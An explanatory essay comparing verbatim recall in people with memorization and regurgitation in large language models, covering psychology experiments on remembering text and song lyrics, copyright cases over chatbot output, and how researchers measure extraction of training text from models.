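# Verbatim Recall in People and Language Models: When Is Regurgitation a Defect?

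## What verbatim recall and regurgitation are

Verbatim recall means producing a text from memory in its exact words. Most people can do this with a few songs, prayers or speeches. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do something that looks very similar when they output long stretches of their training text exactly or almost exactly, which researchers call regurgitation.

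A person asked for the words of a famous song can usually recall the chorus and perhaps a verse. They may have to sing to get started, and when they forget a line, they either stop or put in something that fits the tune. A chatbot may print the complete lyrics, print them with mistakes, decline, or look them up on the web, depending on the song and the software around the model. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, asked ChatGPT for the chorus of the pop hit "Atemlos". According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, comparing the answer with the original was enough to convince the Munich Regional Court in November 2025 that the model had memorized the song.

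People disagree about whether the chatbot did the same thing as the person. According to SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025), OpenAI argued that unintended repetition can occur, but that its models learn only patterns and statistical correlations, and that the output depends on what the user types. A few months earlier William Alsup, a US federal judge hearing authors' claims against the AI company Anthropic, had likened training to reading. Everyone reads and remembers, he reasoned in a passage quoted in Publishers Weekly's *Federal judge rules AI training is fair use in Anthropic copyright case*, and charging people each time they recall a book from memory "would be unthinkable". The US Copyright Office sees a difference in kind. In its view, quoted in Skadden's *Copyright Office Weighs In on AI Training and Fair Use* (2025), people keep only "imperfect impressions" of what they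 read, while AI involves "the creation of perfect copies".

These arguments are partly about different things. The perfect copies are the files a developer uses for training, and they are perfect before any model has learned from them. People can seldom recite a book after reading it. A comparison of recall has to look at what a person or a trained model retains, and at what it takes to elicit it.

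### How people keep text

Someone who has just read a news story can usually retell it but can seldom repeat more than a phrase or two word for word. Readers remember the gist, which is the meaning of the text without its exact wording. People can also remember the exact wording if they rehearse it, as actors and congregations do, and rhyme, metre and melody make it easier to remember.

How much a person seems to remember also depends on the test. In free recall, the person gets no help beyond the request itself. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) had about fifty people read a short story, took the story away, and asked them to reproduce it in as much detail as they could. The researchers scored the responses by embedding similarity, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, so a good paraphrase would score well. The study therefore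 tested free recall of gist rather than verbatim recall, which has to be tested by comparing the words.

In cued recall, the person gets a prompt, such as a title, a first line or a few bars of the melody. In recognition, the person picks out the original wording from alternatives or says whether an item is old or new, without having to produce it. Wang and colleagues also used a version of recognition in which people saw words one at a time and judged whether each had come up before, until they had made three errors.

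People generally recognize far more than they can produce unaided, and a good cue often brings back a line that seemed lost. Psychologists therefore distinguish what is available in memory from what is accessible at a given moment with a given cue. A failure to recite a text shows only that it was not accessible at that moment with that cue.

However, producing the correct words does not prove that a copy was stored. A singer who forgets the last word of a line can often work it out from the rhyme, metre and meaning. This reconstruction sounds the same as remembering. The same problem occurs with language models.

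### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English, a token is about three quarters of a word on average. The model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Given some text, a computer uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. In an example from Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), "cat" may get a higher probability than "chair" or "moon" after "The dog barked at the".

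During training, a program runs the model on real text, checks how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this across an enormous body of text. The procedure includes no step for storing a song or a book, and the finished model contains no separate file of one. Lemley and Cooper stress that even the people who build models typically do not know precisely what a model has retained, or where.

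To generate text, a separate program called the decoding procedure uses the model's probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text so far, and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so in principle the same prompt gives the same output every time. Sampling picks a token at random, weighted by the probabilities, so "Harry" might lead to "Potter" on one run and "Truman" on another, even though the model's weights are the same.

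This process usually produces new text, but it can also reproduce a passage that recurs in the training data, such as the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. Thousands of different surnames follow "Mr. and Mrs." in ordinary writing, so training leaves the probability spread among them. But very few texts contain "Mr. and Mrs. Durs", and nearly all of those are copies of one book or quotations from it. Each copy in the training data pushes the weights towards the same next token, and hardly anything pushes the other way. The same happens for the tokens that follow, because the words before them are even more specific to that book.

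When a user later types the fragment, the model puts nearly all the probability on the token that completes "Dursley". The decoder adds that token to the text, and the longer text makes the book's next token nearly certain. Lemley and Cooper ran this prompt on Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released for public download in 2024. At every step the top-ranked token was far more probable than any other, and greedy decoding produced the book's own words.

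A little arithmetic shows how sure the model has to be. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

P(y₁ … yₙ | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | prompt, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

If a model gives each of a passage's fifty tokens a probability of 0.99, sampling reproduces the passage exactly about 60% of the time. At 0.9 per token, the chance falls to about 0.5%, and at 0.5 it is roughly one in a quadrillion. A model that is merely good at guessing the next token is therefore very unlikely to produce all fifty by luck. Memorization, in the technical sense, is this unusual concentration of probability on a particular training text. Lemley and Cooper somewhat regret the name because it suggests a student preparing for an exam.

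Repetition in the training data accounts for much of verbatim recall. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*, a survey by Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), cites an experiment in which models trained on data with duplicates generated ten times as much memorized text as models trained on data with the duplicates removed. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab tested the effect of repetition directly on Pythia, an older family of open models. They continued training a partly trained model with one passage inserted at a fixed frequency, then compared it with an otherwise identical model trained without the passage. The model needed a good number of repetitions to reproduce a passage verbatim, and later, more capable versions had more difficulty memorizing passages whose tokens had been shuffled than passages in normal order.

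A model uses its general knowledge of language even when it reproduces a text exactly. The Stanford researchers found that in the opening of Harry Potter, "much" in "thank you very much" depended only on the words "thank" and "very". They suggest that a model may memorize some of the tokens and fill in the rest from ordinary usage. They also found a case of pure reconstruction. Pythia 6.9B completed, word for word, a list of medical abbreviations that appeared once in its training data, but a version of the model saved before it had reached that list could do the same.

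Models also have a counterpart to gist. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was in Llama's training data, but when Lemley and Cooper gave Llama 3.1 70B its first sentences, the model continued with fluent, invented prose. That prose still named the book's hero, whom the prompt had not mentioned. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset for studying such effects, distinguishes verbatim memorization from factual memorization, where the model keeps the content but not the wording, and stylistic memorization, where it keeps only the style. Models very often learn facts and styles without memorizing any document word for word, roughly as readers remember the news but not its wording.

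### Held, extractable, emitted and copied text

Much of the disagreement over regurgitation comes from confusing four things: text stored in a model's weights, text that someone could extract from them, text that the model reproduces from them in ordinary use, and text that it only copies from its prompt or a web page.

A model holds a text if the text is stored in its weights, whether or not anyone ever prompts for it. Researchers can't look the text up in the weights, so they infer its presence from the probability the model gives it. Because some passages are easy to guess, they need a baseline. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) run the same test on comparable text that the model cannot have seen, such as a novel the same author published after training ended. They count a probability as evidence of memorization only if it is higher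 than any in the unseen text. Courts have disagreed about the legal consequences. The Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained the lyrics, while Lemley and Cooper note that an English court decided the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself a copy of the pictures in its training data.

Extractable text is the part of the text held in a model's weights that a realistic effort can bring out, and it may be only a small part. For Llama 3.1 70B and *The Da Vinci Code*, Cooper and colleagues found evidence of memorization for 68.5% of the book, but only 12.3% would be almost certain to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Psychologists make a similar distinction between available and accessible memories. Extracting a passage is good evidence that the weights hold it, but failing to extract it is weak evidence that they don't, and the same caution applies to human memory.

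Emitted text is what users receive. It depends on what they ask and on the software around the model, which may block an answer that the model could easily produce. Lemley and Cooper say that researchers have rarely studied how often users receive memorized text, so most published figures describe what a determined tester can get. Lemley and Cooper use "regurgitation" only for unintended reproduction, whereas Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files are in the Computer*, apply it to any exact or near-exact output of training text, whatever the user meant to get. The wider sense suits a comparison with people better, since people recite both on request and without noticing.

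People disagree about where to draw the line between testers and users. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023, it showed GPT-4 continuing *Times* articles from their opening sentences. OpenAI replied that such prompting was misuse and "not typical or allowed user activity". That fairly describes someone pasting in paragraphs of an article to see what follows. It fits GEMA's request for a chorus much less well, because fans often ask for lyrics.

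When a chatbot copies text from its prompt or a web page, the text does not come from its weights. A capable chatbot will repeat a passage the user gives it when asked, whether or not the passage was in its training data. Cooper and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model with a public training set, using 3,000 passages from that set and 3,000 from outside it. The model repeated both groups exactly at equal rates. A chatbot that searches the web for lyrics and quotes the page is doing much the same thing, as is a person reading from a song sheet.

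Some direct comparisons of people and models conflate copying text that is in view with recalling it from memory. Wang and colleagues found that nine models could return strings of up to twenty digits perfectly, while their human participants averaged 6.88 digits. But the models still had the digits in their prompt when they answered, and the people could no longer see theirs. The difference is real, but it doesn't measure what the models memorized during training.

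Cooper and Grimmelmann quote a joke that the economist Tyler Cowen made about the *Times* lawsuit. He said that if you measure a toothpick finely enough and turn its length into binary and then into English, you can find the day's lead article there, so the *Times* should sue the toothpick company. But the measuring instructions would have to contain the article. A request for the chorus of "Atemlos" contains the title and none of the lyrics, so the words have to come from the model's weights or from a search. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* describes a way to check, which is to make the simple request several times with online search off and see whether the answers agree.

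Of the four, only held text comes from training on a song. Lyrics from a web page may raise their own problems, but training doesn't cause them, and where a filter lets memorized lyrics through, the filter is also at fault. A complaint about training has to be about what the weights hold and how easily it can be drawn out. But there is nothing wrong with a person who knows a song by heart, and schools have long had children memorize poems, so holding a text is not a fault in itself. Any fault must therefore lie in how the model holds or recalls it. People who see a fault there usually point to the recall's fidelity, its scale, or how easily a stranger can prompt it. The question is which of these differences, if any, makes the model's recall a fault in its training, and whether the remedy is then to suppress the output or remove the memory.

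## What people remember word for word, and which cues bring it out

Calling a model's recall too exact, too extensive or too easy to prompt implies a comparison, usually with people. Psychologists have measured people's memory for exact wording since at least the 1960s, and their results range from little better than guessing to nearly nine words in ten. Much of that variation comes from how often people had encountered the text before and how much help the tester gave them.

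### After one reading or hearing

People lose the wording of an ordinary sentence within about half a minute of hearing it. Psychologists showed this in the 1960s by playing recorded passages to ninety-six listeners and asking, after each passage, whether a test sentence was identical to one they had heard or changed. Some changes altered the meaning, and others altered only the form, as when "the dog chased the cat" becomes "the cat was chased by the dog". Listeners caught both kinds of change when the test came straight after the original sentence. After another 80 syllables of the passage, or roughly 25 seconds of speech, they still noticed changes of meaning but did little better than chance on changes of form.

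People can remember some sentences word for word after a single hearing, even when they don't expect a memory test. *Incidental verbatim memory for language* (Gurevich, Johnson and Goldberg, 2010) tested this with 300-word texts that lacked the emotional or conversational language people are known to remember well. Participants recognized and recalled whole sentences at rates above chance, even when the researchers controlled for vocabulary and memory of the gist, so they were not simply choosing sentences that fitted the story. Six days later, when asked only to describe some scenes, participants reproduced sentences they had heard before. (If they took those sentences for their own, this was a small case of cryptomnesia, the unknowing reproduction of something remembered.) The usual explanation, that listeners keep the words only until they have worked out the meaning, is therefore incomplete.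 However, a person could score above chance by remembering only a few sentences from a whole text.

Kuhbandner (2020), in *Long-Lasting Verbatim Memory for the Words of Books After a Single Reading*, measured how much of a book's exact wording readers remember. Forty-one students in Germany read 32 pages (3,772 words) of a popular book about the brain on an e-reader that did not let them turn back. They thought they were judging how well the book taught its subject. Each page had two versions, which differed only in that one replaced an unimportant word with a synonym. For example, a sentence about "our current knowledge" of the brain used *gegenwärtiges* in one version and *momentanes* in the other, both of which mean "current". Some students read one version and some read the other, so that a general preference for the author's own wording would not be mistaken for memory. Afterwards, the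 students saw both versions of a page side by side, with the two words underlined, and chose the one they had read.

A student who remembers nothing will still choose correctly about half the time, so the scores need a correction for lucky guesses:

share remembered = 2 × share correct − 100%

If students remember 20% of the words and guess at the other 80%, they get half of the guesses right and score 60%, which the formula converts back to 20%. By this measure, students remembered 20.9% of the tested words immediately after reading. A week later, they scored 7.2% on pages that the first test had left out. This is not reliably above chance, because students with no memory of the wording would score at least that well about one time in twelve.

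Kuhbandner draws a stronger conclusion from the delayed test, that the students had an unconscious memory for wording that did not fade at all. After each choice, the students said whether they had known the answer or guessed. Immediately after reading, they claimed to know on about a quarter of the choices, and they were right on 78% of those. A week later they almost never claimed to know, and when they did they were usually wrong. But on the choices they called guesses, the corrected score was 9.8% immediately and 9.3% a week later. Both scores only just reach statistical significance, and only on a one-sided test. The immediate test also covered just the first half of the chapter, while the later one covered all of it, so a difference in difficulty between pages could have hidden some forgetting, as Kuhbandner acknowledges. The immediate result looks sound, but the claim about permanence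 needs a larger sample.

These readers could not have recited a fifth of the chapter either. The test covered one minor word on each page, 32 in all, and each time readers chose between two words on the screen, one of which was right. That choice takes only enough memory to lean towards one word, whereas reciting a page means finding every word, in order, among all those that would make sense there.

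A forced choice also picks up memories that people don't know they have. In an old-or-new test, someone who doesn't feel they have met the item says "new", so a faint memory goes unrecorded. When people have to choose between two items, a faint memory can lead them to the right one even if they think they are guessing. For this reason the students were told to follow their "gut feelings". Kuhbandner describes an earlier experiment with pictures in which people said they were guessing on 94.5% of the trials but still remembered 14.1% of the pictures a day after seeing them, with the same correction for luck.

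Someone who has read a textbook once may therefore get multiple-choice questions right and still be unable to answer open ones. Kuhbandner contrasts this with Kim Peek, an American savant who reportedly read Tom Clancy's *The Hunt for Red October* in under an hour and a half. Four months later, Peek could name a minor character when asked, give the page, and quote several passages word for word. Ordinary readers may keep traces of the wording, but they can't retrieve them as Peek did. In the terms used earlier for models, a forced-choice score is evidence that a person holds some of the text, and a recitation shows how much of it can be drawn out.

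### Texts known for years

People do far better with texts they have met many times. In *Very long-term memory for prose and verse*, Rubin (1977) asked American undergraduates to recall five passages they had learned while growing up, including the 23rd Psalm and "The Star-Spangled Banner". They remembered only parts of the passages, but they remembered those parts word for word. Rubin found no sign that they had filled the gaps with plausible wording of their own, as people do with passages learned in a laboratory. He did not control how the students had learned the texts, how much they had practised or how long ago they had last heard them. Even so, the results were among the most regular in cognitive psychology, and fifth- and sixth-grade children showed much the same pattern as the adults.

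The students remembered the openings best, an advantage that psychologists call primacy. Their recall also tended to start and stop where a speaker would pause for breath. Rubin explained both findings with a simple model called associative chaining. On this model, people store the wording in short units, and each unit brings out the next, so that "O say can you see" leads to "by the dawn's early light". If a link fails, everything after it becomes hard to reach. The probabilities of the links multiply, as token probabilities do in a language model. For example, if each unit brought out the next nine times in ten, 90% of people would reach the second unit, 81% the third and 39% the tenth, even if all of them had the whole text in memory.

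Prompts helped the students past the breaks. The prompts were function words (grammatical words such as "the" and "of"), the first letters of words, or the music. All three raised recall and reduced the advantage of the opening. Function words carry almost no meaning, so they could hardly have helped if the students had forgotten the rest of the passage. More likely, the students still remembered the later lines and needed a cue to resume the sequence.

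Even professionals can make mistakes in the middle of a memorized text. Christina Aguilera got the words of the US anthem wrong at the 2011 Super Bowl, and later said she had been so caught up in the song that she lost her place. Macmillan's textbook page *A Demonstration of the Serial Position Effect* uses her mistake as its example and notes that most Americans remember the beginning and end of the anthem but have trouble with the middle. A simple chain, in which each line cues the next, would explain the trouble in the middle but not the recovery at the end. People probably have another way of recalling the last lines, and the tune may be part of it.

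People recall pop lyrics in a similar way. In *Memorabeatlia* (1990), seventy-six undergraduates received the titles and first lines of Beatles songs and tried to recall the rest. They produced only 21% of the lines, and their few errors rarely broke the rhythm, rhyme scheme or theme of the song. To test whether the errors came from mishearing the records, fourteen students transcribed a song instead of recalling it. They made fewer mistakes than the students working from memory, and different ones, which suggests that most of the errors arose in remembering.

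The best predictors of whether students would recall a line from a song were how often it was repeated and how early it first appeared. That favours opening lines and choruses, the parts most people can sing. Language models are also more likely to recall text that is repeated in their training data.

The same project gave another 704 students the reverse task of naming 25 Beatles songs from one line each. The best predictor of success was whether the line shared words with the title. A line can therefore be easy to recall but a poor cue for its song if its words have nothing to do with the title.

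The 21% figure comes from American students recalling songs by one of the most famous bands in the world, from a cue that included the first line. Rubin also used passages that students could be expected to have learned in childhood. Neither project sampled the thousands of songs, sermons, advertisements and books that the same people had encountered but could not recite. The results show how people recall texts they know. The share of everything they have heard that they could recite must be far smaller, and neither project measured it. The results are also weak evidence about older people and about communities where reciting long texts is still a normal part of education or worship.

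### Verse, melody and rhyme

Most of the texts that people can recite for years are in verse or set to music, and their form is part of the reason. Psychologists have compared verse and prose by playing students recordings of either rhymed poems by A. E. Housman or prose episodes from a medieval Japanese tale. After a delay, the students judged whether a test phrase was exactly what they had heard, a rewording of it, or something with a different meaning. As the delay grew from about 5 seconds to about 29, students who had heard prose became worse at telling the original from a rewording. Students who had heard verse did not, although they became worse at noticing changes of meaning.

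The experimenters then repeated the comparison with silent reading, using the *Rubaiyat of Omar Khayyam* for the verse. The difference remained, so it could not have come from the way a speaker read the poems aloud. In half of the tests they also swapped the phrases, so that the reworded line stood in the poem and the poet's own line might appear as the wrong answer. Students therefore could not succeed just by choosing whichever line sounded more like poetry.

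A likely explanation is that many wordings of a prose sentence would do equally well, so a reader who has understood it loses little by forgetting the exact words. In a poem, rhythm and rhyme tie each line to its neighbours, and a small change in the words can break the pattern. The experiments could not separate the effects of rhyme and rhythm. They also tested recognition over less than half a minute, so they may not explain how people can recite a psalm decades after learning it.

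People learning the words of a new song often do worse with the tune than without it. Thirty-six French-speaking students, half of them trained musicians, each learned unfamiliar songs by a Quebec folk singer, a line or two at a time. Students who heard a song and sang it back recalled 60% of the words. Those who heard it sung and then spoke the words recalled 71%, and those who heard the words spoken over the melody and spoke them back recalled 74%. Musical training made no difference. When singers forgot a line, they also missed the next one 71% of the time, compared with 55% for speakers, so singing seems to make people rely more on the order of the lines. About twenty minutes later the students wrote down what they could remember, and none of the three methods was reliably better than the others. When twelve of them came back months later to learn more songs, they again recalled less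 when singing than when speaking, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

Several earlier experiments found that people remembered words better after hearing them sung, while others found no benefit or even a loss. Some of the benefit seems to arise because people sing more slowly than they speak. When researchers compressed a sung text to the length of the spoken version, the advantage disappeared. The tune also has to be simple and repetitive, since a complicated melody can make the words harder to remember. More recently, *Melodies are not a useful mnemonic cue for immediate word recall* (2025) reported that familiar melodies were no more useful than unfamiliar ones. Bloom (2023) interprets the wider evidence more favourably, as showing that music may serve as a context to which other memories attach.

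These findings don't contradict the benefit that Rubin's students got from music, because those students already knew the words. Someone learning a new song has to learn the words and the tune together, and effort spent on one may take away from the other. After years of singing them together, the person can use the tune as a cue to roughly how many syllables the next line needs and where the stresses fall, which rules out most of the lines they might otherwise produce.

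Ruling out alternatives can be surprisingly powerful. Rubin and Wallace (1989), in *Rhyme and Reason*, showed this with single words. Students at Duke University heard either a rhyme sound, such as "ost", or a category, such as "a mythical being", or both together. They had ten seconds to respond with a word that fitted. The researchers counted how often fifty responses to each cue included a particular target word, such as "ghost":

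| Target word | Cues | Rhyme alone | Category alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ghost | -ost, a mythical being | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| steel | -eel, a building material | 0% | 4% | 100% |
| year | -ear, a unit of time | 4% | 0% | 100% |
| cat | -at, a four-footed animal | 22% | 12% | 82% |
| dog | -og, a four-footed animal | 18% | 62% | 36% |
| Average of 110 words | | 19% | 14% | 97% |

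If the effects of a rhyme cue and a category cue simply added up, the two together would produce the target word at most 33% of the time on average. They actually produced it 97% of the time. Rubin and Wallace explain the gap by counting the answers that each cue allows. Fifty responses to a typical rhyme sound included about 11 different words, and fifty responses to a typical category included about 12. When students had both cues, their responses included 1.3 different words on average. Hardly anyone thinks of "ghost" on hearing "a mythical being", but it is the only mythical being most people know whose name ends in "-ost". "Dog" is a much more obvious four-footed animal, but "frog" and "hog" also fit both cues, so the two cues together produce "dog" less often than the category does alone.

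Some of the contrast might have been luck, because the researchers had picked out the most extreme examples. They therefore tested "ghost", "steel", "year", "cat", "dog" and "sad" again on new students, with 90 people for each type of cue. For "ghost", "steel" and "year", the pair of cues again produced the target every time, while the separate cues almost never did. For the other three words, the pair succeeded about 74% of the time. The researchers also tried a different kind of cue, pairing a word related in meaning with a word that rhymed, as "mirror" and "pass" lead to "glass". They estimated that either cue would produce its target about 5.5% of the time, but together the cues succeeded 86.5% of the time.

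These students worked out that "ghost" would fit, as a singer does when reconstructing a forgotten rhyme. None of them had studied a list of words or learned a text, so they were not remembering the word from a particular passage.

Such pairs of cues don't always work. When Rubin and Wallace checked arbitrary combinations of rhymes and categories in existing lists of people's responses, they found a word that fitted both in only about 3% of cases. In a song, the writer has already found a word that fits. Rhyme is a poor cue in many laboratory experiments but a common memory aid outside them, partly because experimenters usually separate rhyme from meaning, while songs combine them. Rhyme and meaning together also keep ballads recognizable as they pass from singer to singer. In the rhyme "She rode a dappled bay … one hour before day", "bay" may become "gray" and later change back, but singers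 don't change it to "quarter horse", which would break the rhyme.

### Learning an epic on purpose

A person willing to work at it can recall much longer texts. John Basinger, who describes himself as a theatre person, began memorizing Milton's *Paradise Lost* in 1993, at 58, while walking on a treadmill. The poem has twelve books, with 10,565 lines and more than 60,000 words. He usually studied for about an hour a day, often in chunks of seven lines, and performed the books he had finished while he learned the next. In December 2001 he recited the entire poem over three days. He estimated that learning it took 3,000 to 4,000 hours, or 17 to 23 minutes per line.

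Seamon, Punjabi and Busch, in *Memorising Milton's Paradise Lost*, tested Basinger, whom they call JB, when he was 74 and did not know beforehand what the test would involve. One of the researchers read him two successive lines and asked him to recite the next ten word for word, much as researchers test language models. For the opening of Book X, the cue was "Meanwhile the heinous and despiteful act / Of Satan done in Paradise, and how", and the passage to recite began "He in the serpent had perverted Eve". JB had two trials for each book, one at its opening and one near its middle, or 24 in all.

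JB got 88% of the words right. Much of what he missed was in two passages, the middle of Book VII, where he recalled 42% of the words, and the middle of Book XI, where he recalled 24%. He averaged about 93% across the other 22 passages. In an interview afterwards, he said Book VII was his least favourite and the hardest to perform. He also said Books XI and XII were harder to retrieve than earlier ones, perhaps because he had practised them least.

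He recalled the poem about as well without information about where he was in it, although the researchers had expected him to struggle. For half of the trials, they went through the books in order and told him the book and whether the passage came from its opening or its middle. For the other half, they jumped around in the poem and told him nothing about the location. On most trials, he could also continue from the middle of a book almost as well as from the beginning. Years of performing seem to have given him many places to start, so a single chain running from the first line to the last would describe his memory poorly.

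Two lines were not always enough for JB to continue, so the researchers gave him extra words from the passage when he got stuck. He needed none on 11 of the 24 trials and an average of 3.5 on the rest. His errors were mostly omissions. Per ten lines, he left out an average of 5.25 words and changed or added 1.42. The students who recalled familiar passages and Beatles songs also left out a great deal but got little wrong.

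He recalled the poem even more exactly after rehearsing for a performance. Seamon and colleagues checked the same passages in a video of his January 2000 performance of the first five books and found that he had recited about 97% or 98% of the words correctly. He kept a copy of the poem nearby, and when he went blank, he looked at it and carried on from memory. An audience might still reasonably say that he knows the poem by heart.

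JB's memory is otherwise ordinary for his age, and he forgets names and appointments. He used no special memory techniques and attributes his success to repeating the poem and understanding it thoroughly. Seamon and colleagues compare this with the way actors learn a part, by studying the exact words to work out what a character wants. They conclude that exceptional memorizers "are made, not born".

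JB's results show that a person can learn a text of 60,000 words well enough to continue it from almost any point, given thousands of hours. They don't show how many other people could do it, or how well he would have done with 60,000 words of prose. JB had worked in theatre and learned poems before, and he chose both the task and the text. His everyday memory was ordinary, so a general gift is unlikely, but he might still have been unusually good at learning verse. Nobody knows how many people have tried something similar and given up. Seamon and colleagues note that older accounts of comparable feats, including one published in 1917 about scholars in Poland who had memorized the entire Talmud, rest more on anecdote than on measurement.

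## How extraction from language models is measured, and the rates found

Researchers test a language model much as Seamon and colleagues tested JB, by supplying the start of a passage and checking whether the right words follow. A computer can test tens of thousands of passages in a few hours. Published results range from recovering almost no text to recovering nearly a whole book. Part of that spread reflects real differences between models and between texts, but a good deal of it comes from the testers' choices about which passages to try, how long a prompt to give and what to count as a success. The models tested were released between 2019 and 2025.

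### The standard test

The usual test has four steps.

1. Take 100 tokens in a row from a document in the training data.
2. Give the model the first 50 tokens, the prefix, as its whole prompt.
3. Generate 50 more tokens with greedy decoding.
4. Compare the result with the 50 tokens that actually came next in the document, the suffix. If even one token differs, the passage fails.

The extraction rate is the share of tested passages that pass. Fifty tokens of English are roughly 38 words, too many for a model to guess correctly.

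Shorter suffixes measure extraction much less reliably. In their 2026 comparison of training text with unseen text, Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B (2025) on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. With 10-token suffixes, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages and about 1.84% of the unseen ones, which suggests that roughly a quarter of the apparent extraction was good guessing. With 50-token suffixes, the rates were 0.74% and about 0.04%, and the single unseen passage it completed contained text from the training data.

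Psychologists correct a forced-choice score for lucky guesses, and a similar correction works here:

memorization rate = share of training passages that pass − share of comparable unseen passages that pass

Cooper and colleagues also scored each suffix by the probability the model gave it, rather than as a pass or fail, and set the threshold so that only about one unseen passage in a thousand would reach it. By this measure, OLMo 2 32B had memorized 2.64% of the 50-token suffixes and 1.06% of the 10-token ones, although the 10-token suffixes had passed the greedy test ten times as often as the 50-token ones. A study that counts short matches and tests only training text can therefore greatly overstate how much a model has memorized.

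### Model size, repetition and the length of the prompt

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022), from Google and two universities, did much to establish the 50-token test. The researchers ran it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models from 2021 with 125 million to 6 billion weights. The models were trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte text collection, so the researchers could look up exactly what text was in the training data and how many times it appeared.

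The main sample deliberately included as many passages with hundreds of copies in the Pile as passages with only a few, although rarely repeated passages are far more common in real training data. This made it possible to see how repetition affects extraction, but it also raised all the rates.

Within the GPT-Neo family, a model with ten times as many weights completed about 19 percentage points more of the sample. To check whether larger models were just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, an older family trained on different web text. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The GPT-Neo models were steadily more likely to complete passages with more copies in the Pile, though they also completed some with only a few.

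Prefix length also had a large effect. The 6-billion-weight model completed 33% of the sample after a 50-token prefix and 65% after a 450-token prefix. The weights were the same in both cases, so the longer prompts brought out memories that were available in the model but not accessible with the shorter ones.

The 33% and 65% come from a sample that favoured repeated text, so they are not estimates of how much of the Pile the model had memorized. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the same model had memorized at least 1% of its training data as a whole.

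### Allowing more than one try

Greedy decoding produces a single answer, but most chatbots sample their answers, and users can ask again. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Pythia 12B (2023) where this matters. The model ranked the correct token first for each of the first 36 tokens of a suffix, but ranked the correct 37th token second. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different token, and the text then drifted away from the original. The standard test counts this as a failed extraction. But when the 37th token was correct, the model ranked every later correct token first, and the whole suffix had a 16.2% chance of being generated under ordinary sampling.

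Hayes and colleagues therefore measure a passage's extraction probability, the chance that a model, sampled once after a given prefix, outputs the exact suffix. It is the product of the suffix's token probabilities, as in the formula given earlier. Computing it takes a single pass of the model over the passage, without generating any text.

The chance of success over several tries follows directly. If the extraction probability is p, one try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, n of them all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

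P(at least one success in n tries) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A passage with p = 0.01 comes out once in a hundred tries on average, but the chance of getting it at least once in a hundred tries is only about 63%, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. To reach 95%, a tester would need 299 tries. Hayes and colleagues checked this calculation by having Pythia 6.9B generate 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the results matched the prediction.

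To turn these probabilities into a rate, the tester has to choose a minimum probability for counting a passage as extractable. Several studies use 0.1%, or one try in a thousand. To reach that minimum over 50 tokens, the model must give each correct token a probability of about 87% on average.

The 0.1% minimum is far too strict as a test of memorization alone. In the comparison with unseen books described earlier, Cooper and colleagues arrived at thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, depending on the book. By that standard, the model had memorized 53.3% of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*. However, extracting a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ tries for 95% confidence, which is nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand tries a second. The 0.1%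 minimum misses a lot of memorized text, but a patient tester could actually extract the text it counts.

Even with this strict minimum, allowing repeated tries reveals much more extraction than a single greedy attempt. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, applied both methods to the same passages from three older books, using Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. The table gives the share of 50-token suffixes that the model reproduced exactly.

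| Book | One greedy try | Extraction probability of at least 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| *The Great Gatsby* | 7.24% | 20.91% |
| *Winnie the Pooh* | 3.75% | 10.86% |
| *Orlando* | 0.11% | 0.31% |

The greedy test found only about a third as many passages in each book. As a check, the researchers ran both methods on 10,457 passages from a book outside the training data, and neither found any. Even the tiny rates for *Orlando* may overstate how much of Virginia Woolf's own prose the model has memorized, since the two examples the researchers print are her quotations from Joseph Addison and from *Gulliver's Travels*.

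The 21% for *Gatsby* includes passages that would come out only once in a thousand tries, so a person who asked once would see much less of the book. The 7% is what greedy decoding produces every time. Hayes and colleagues note that the technical reports for new models, including Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, routinely give extraction rates from this greedy test. Those rates could be well below what a persistent user would get.

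### Matches that are almost exact

The standard test requires an exact match, so a single wrong comma fails a passage, even if the error is in the reference text. The copy of *The Great Gatsby* that Cooper, Lemley and colleagues used has a misprint, "whe Daisy" for "when Daisy". Llama 2 70B gave the misprinted passage an extraction probability of zero, but it gave versions within a few tokens of it a combined probability of 86%, and the most likely of these corrected the misprint. An exact test would wrongly count this passage as one the model could not reproduce.

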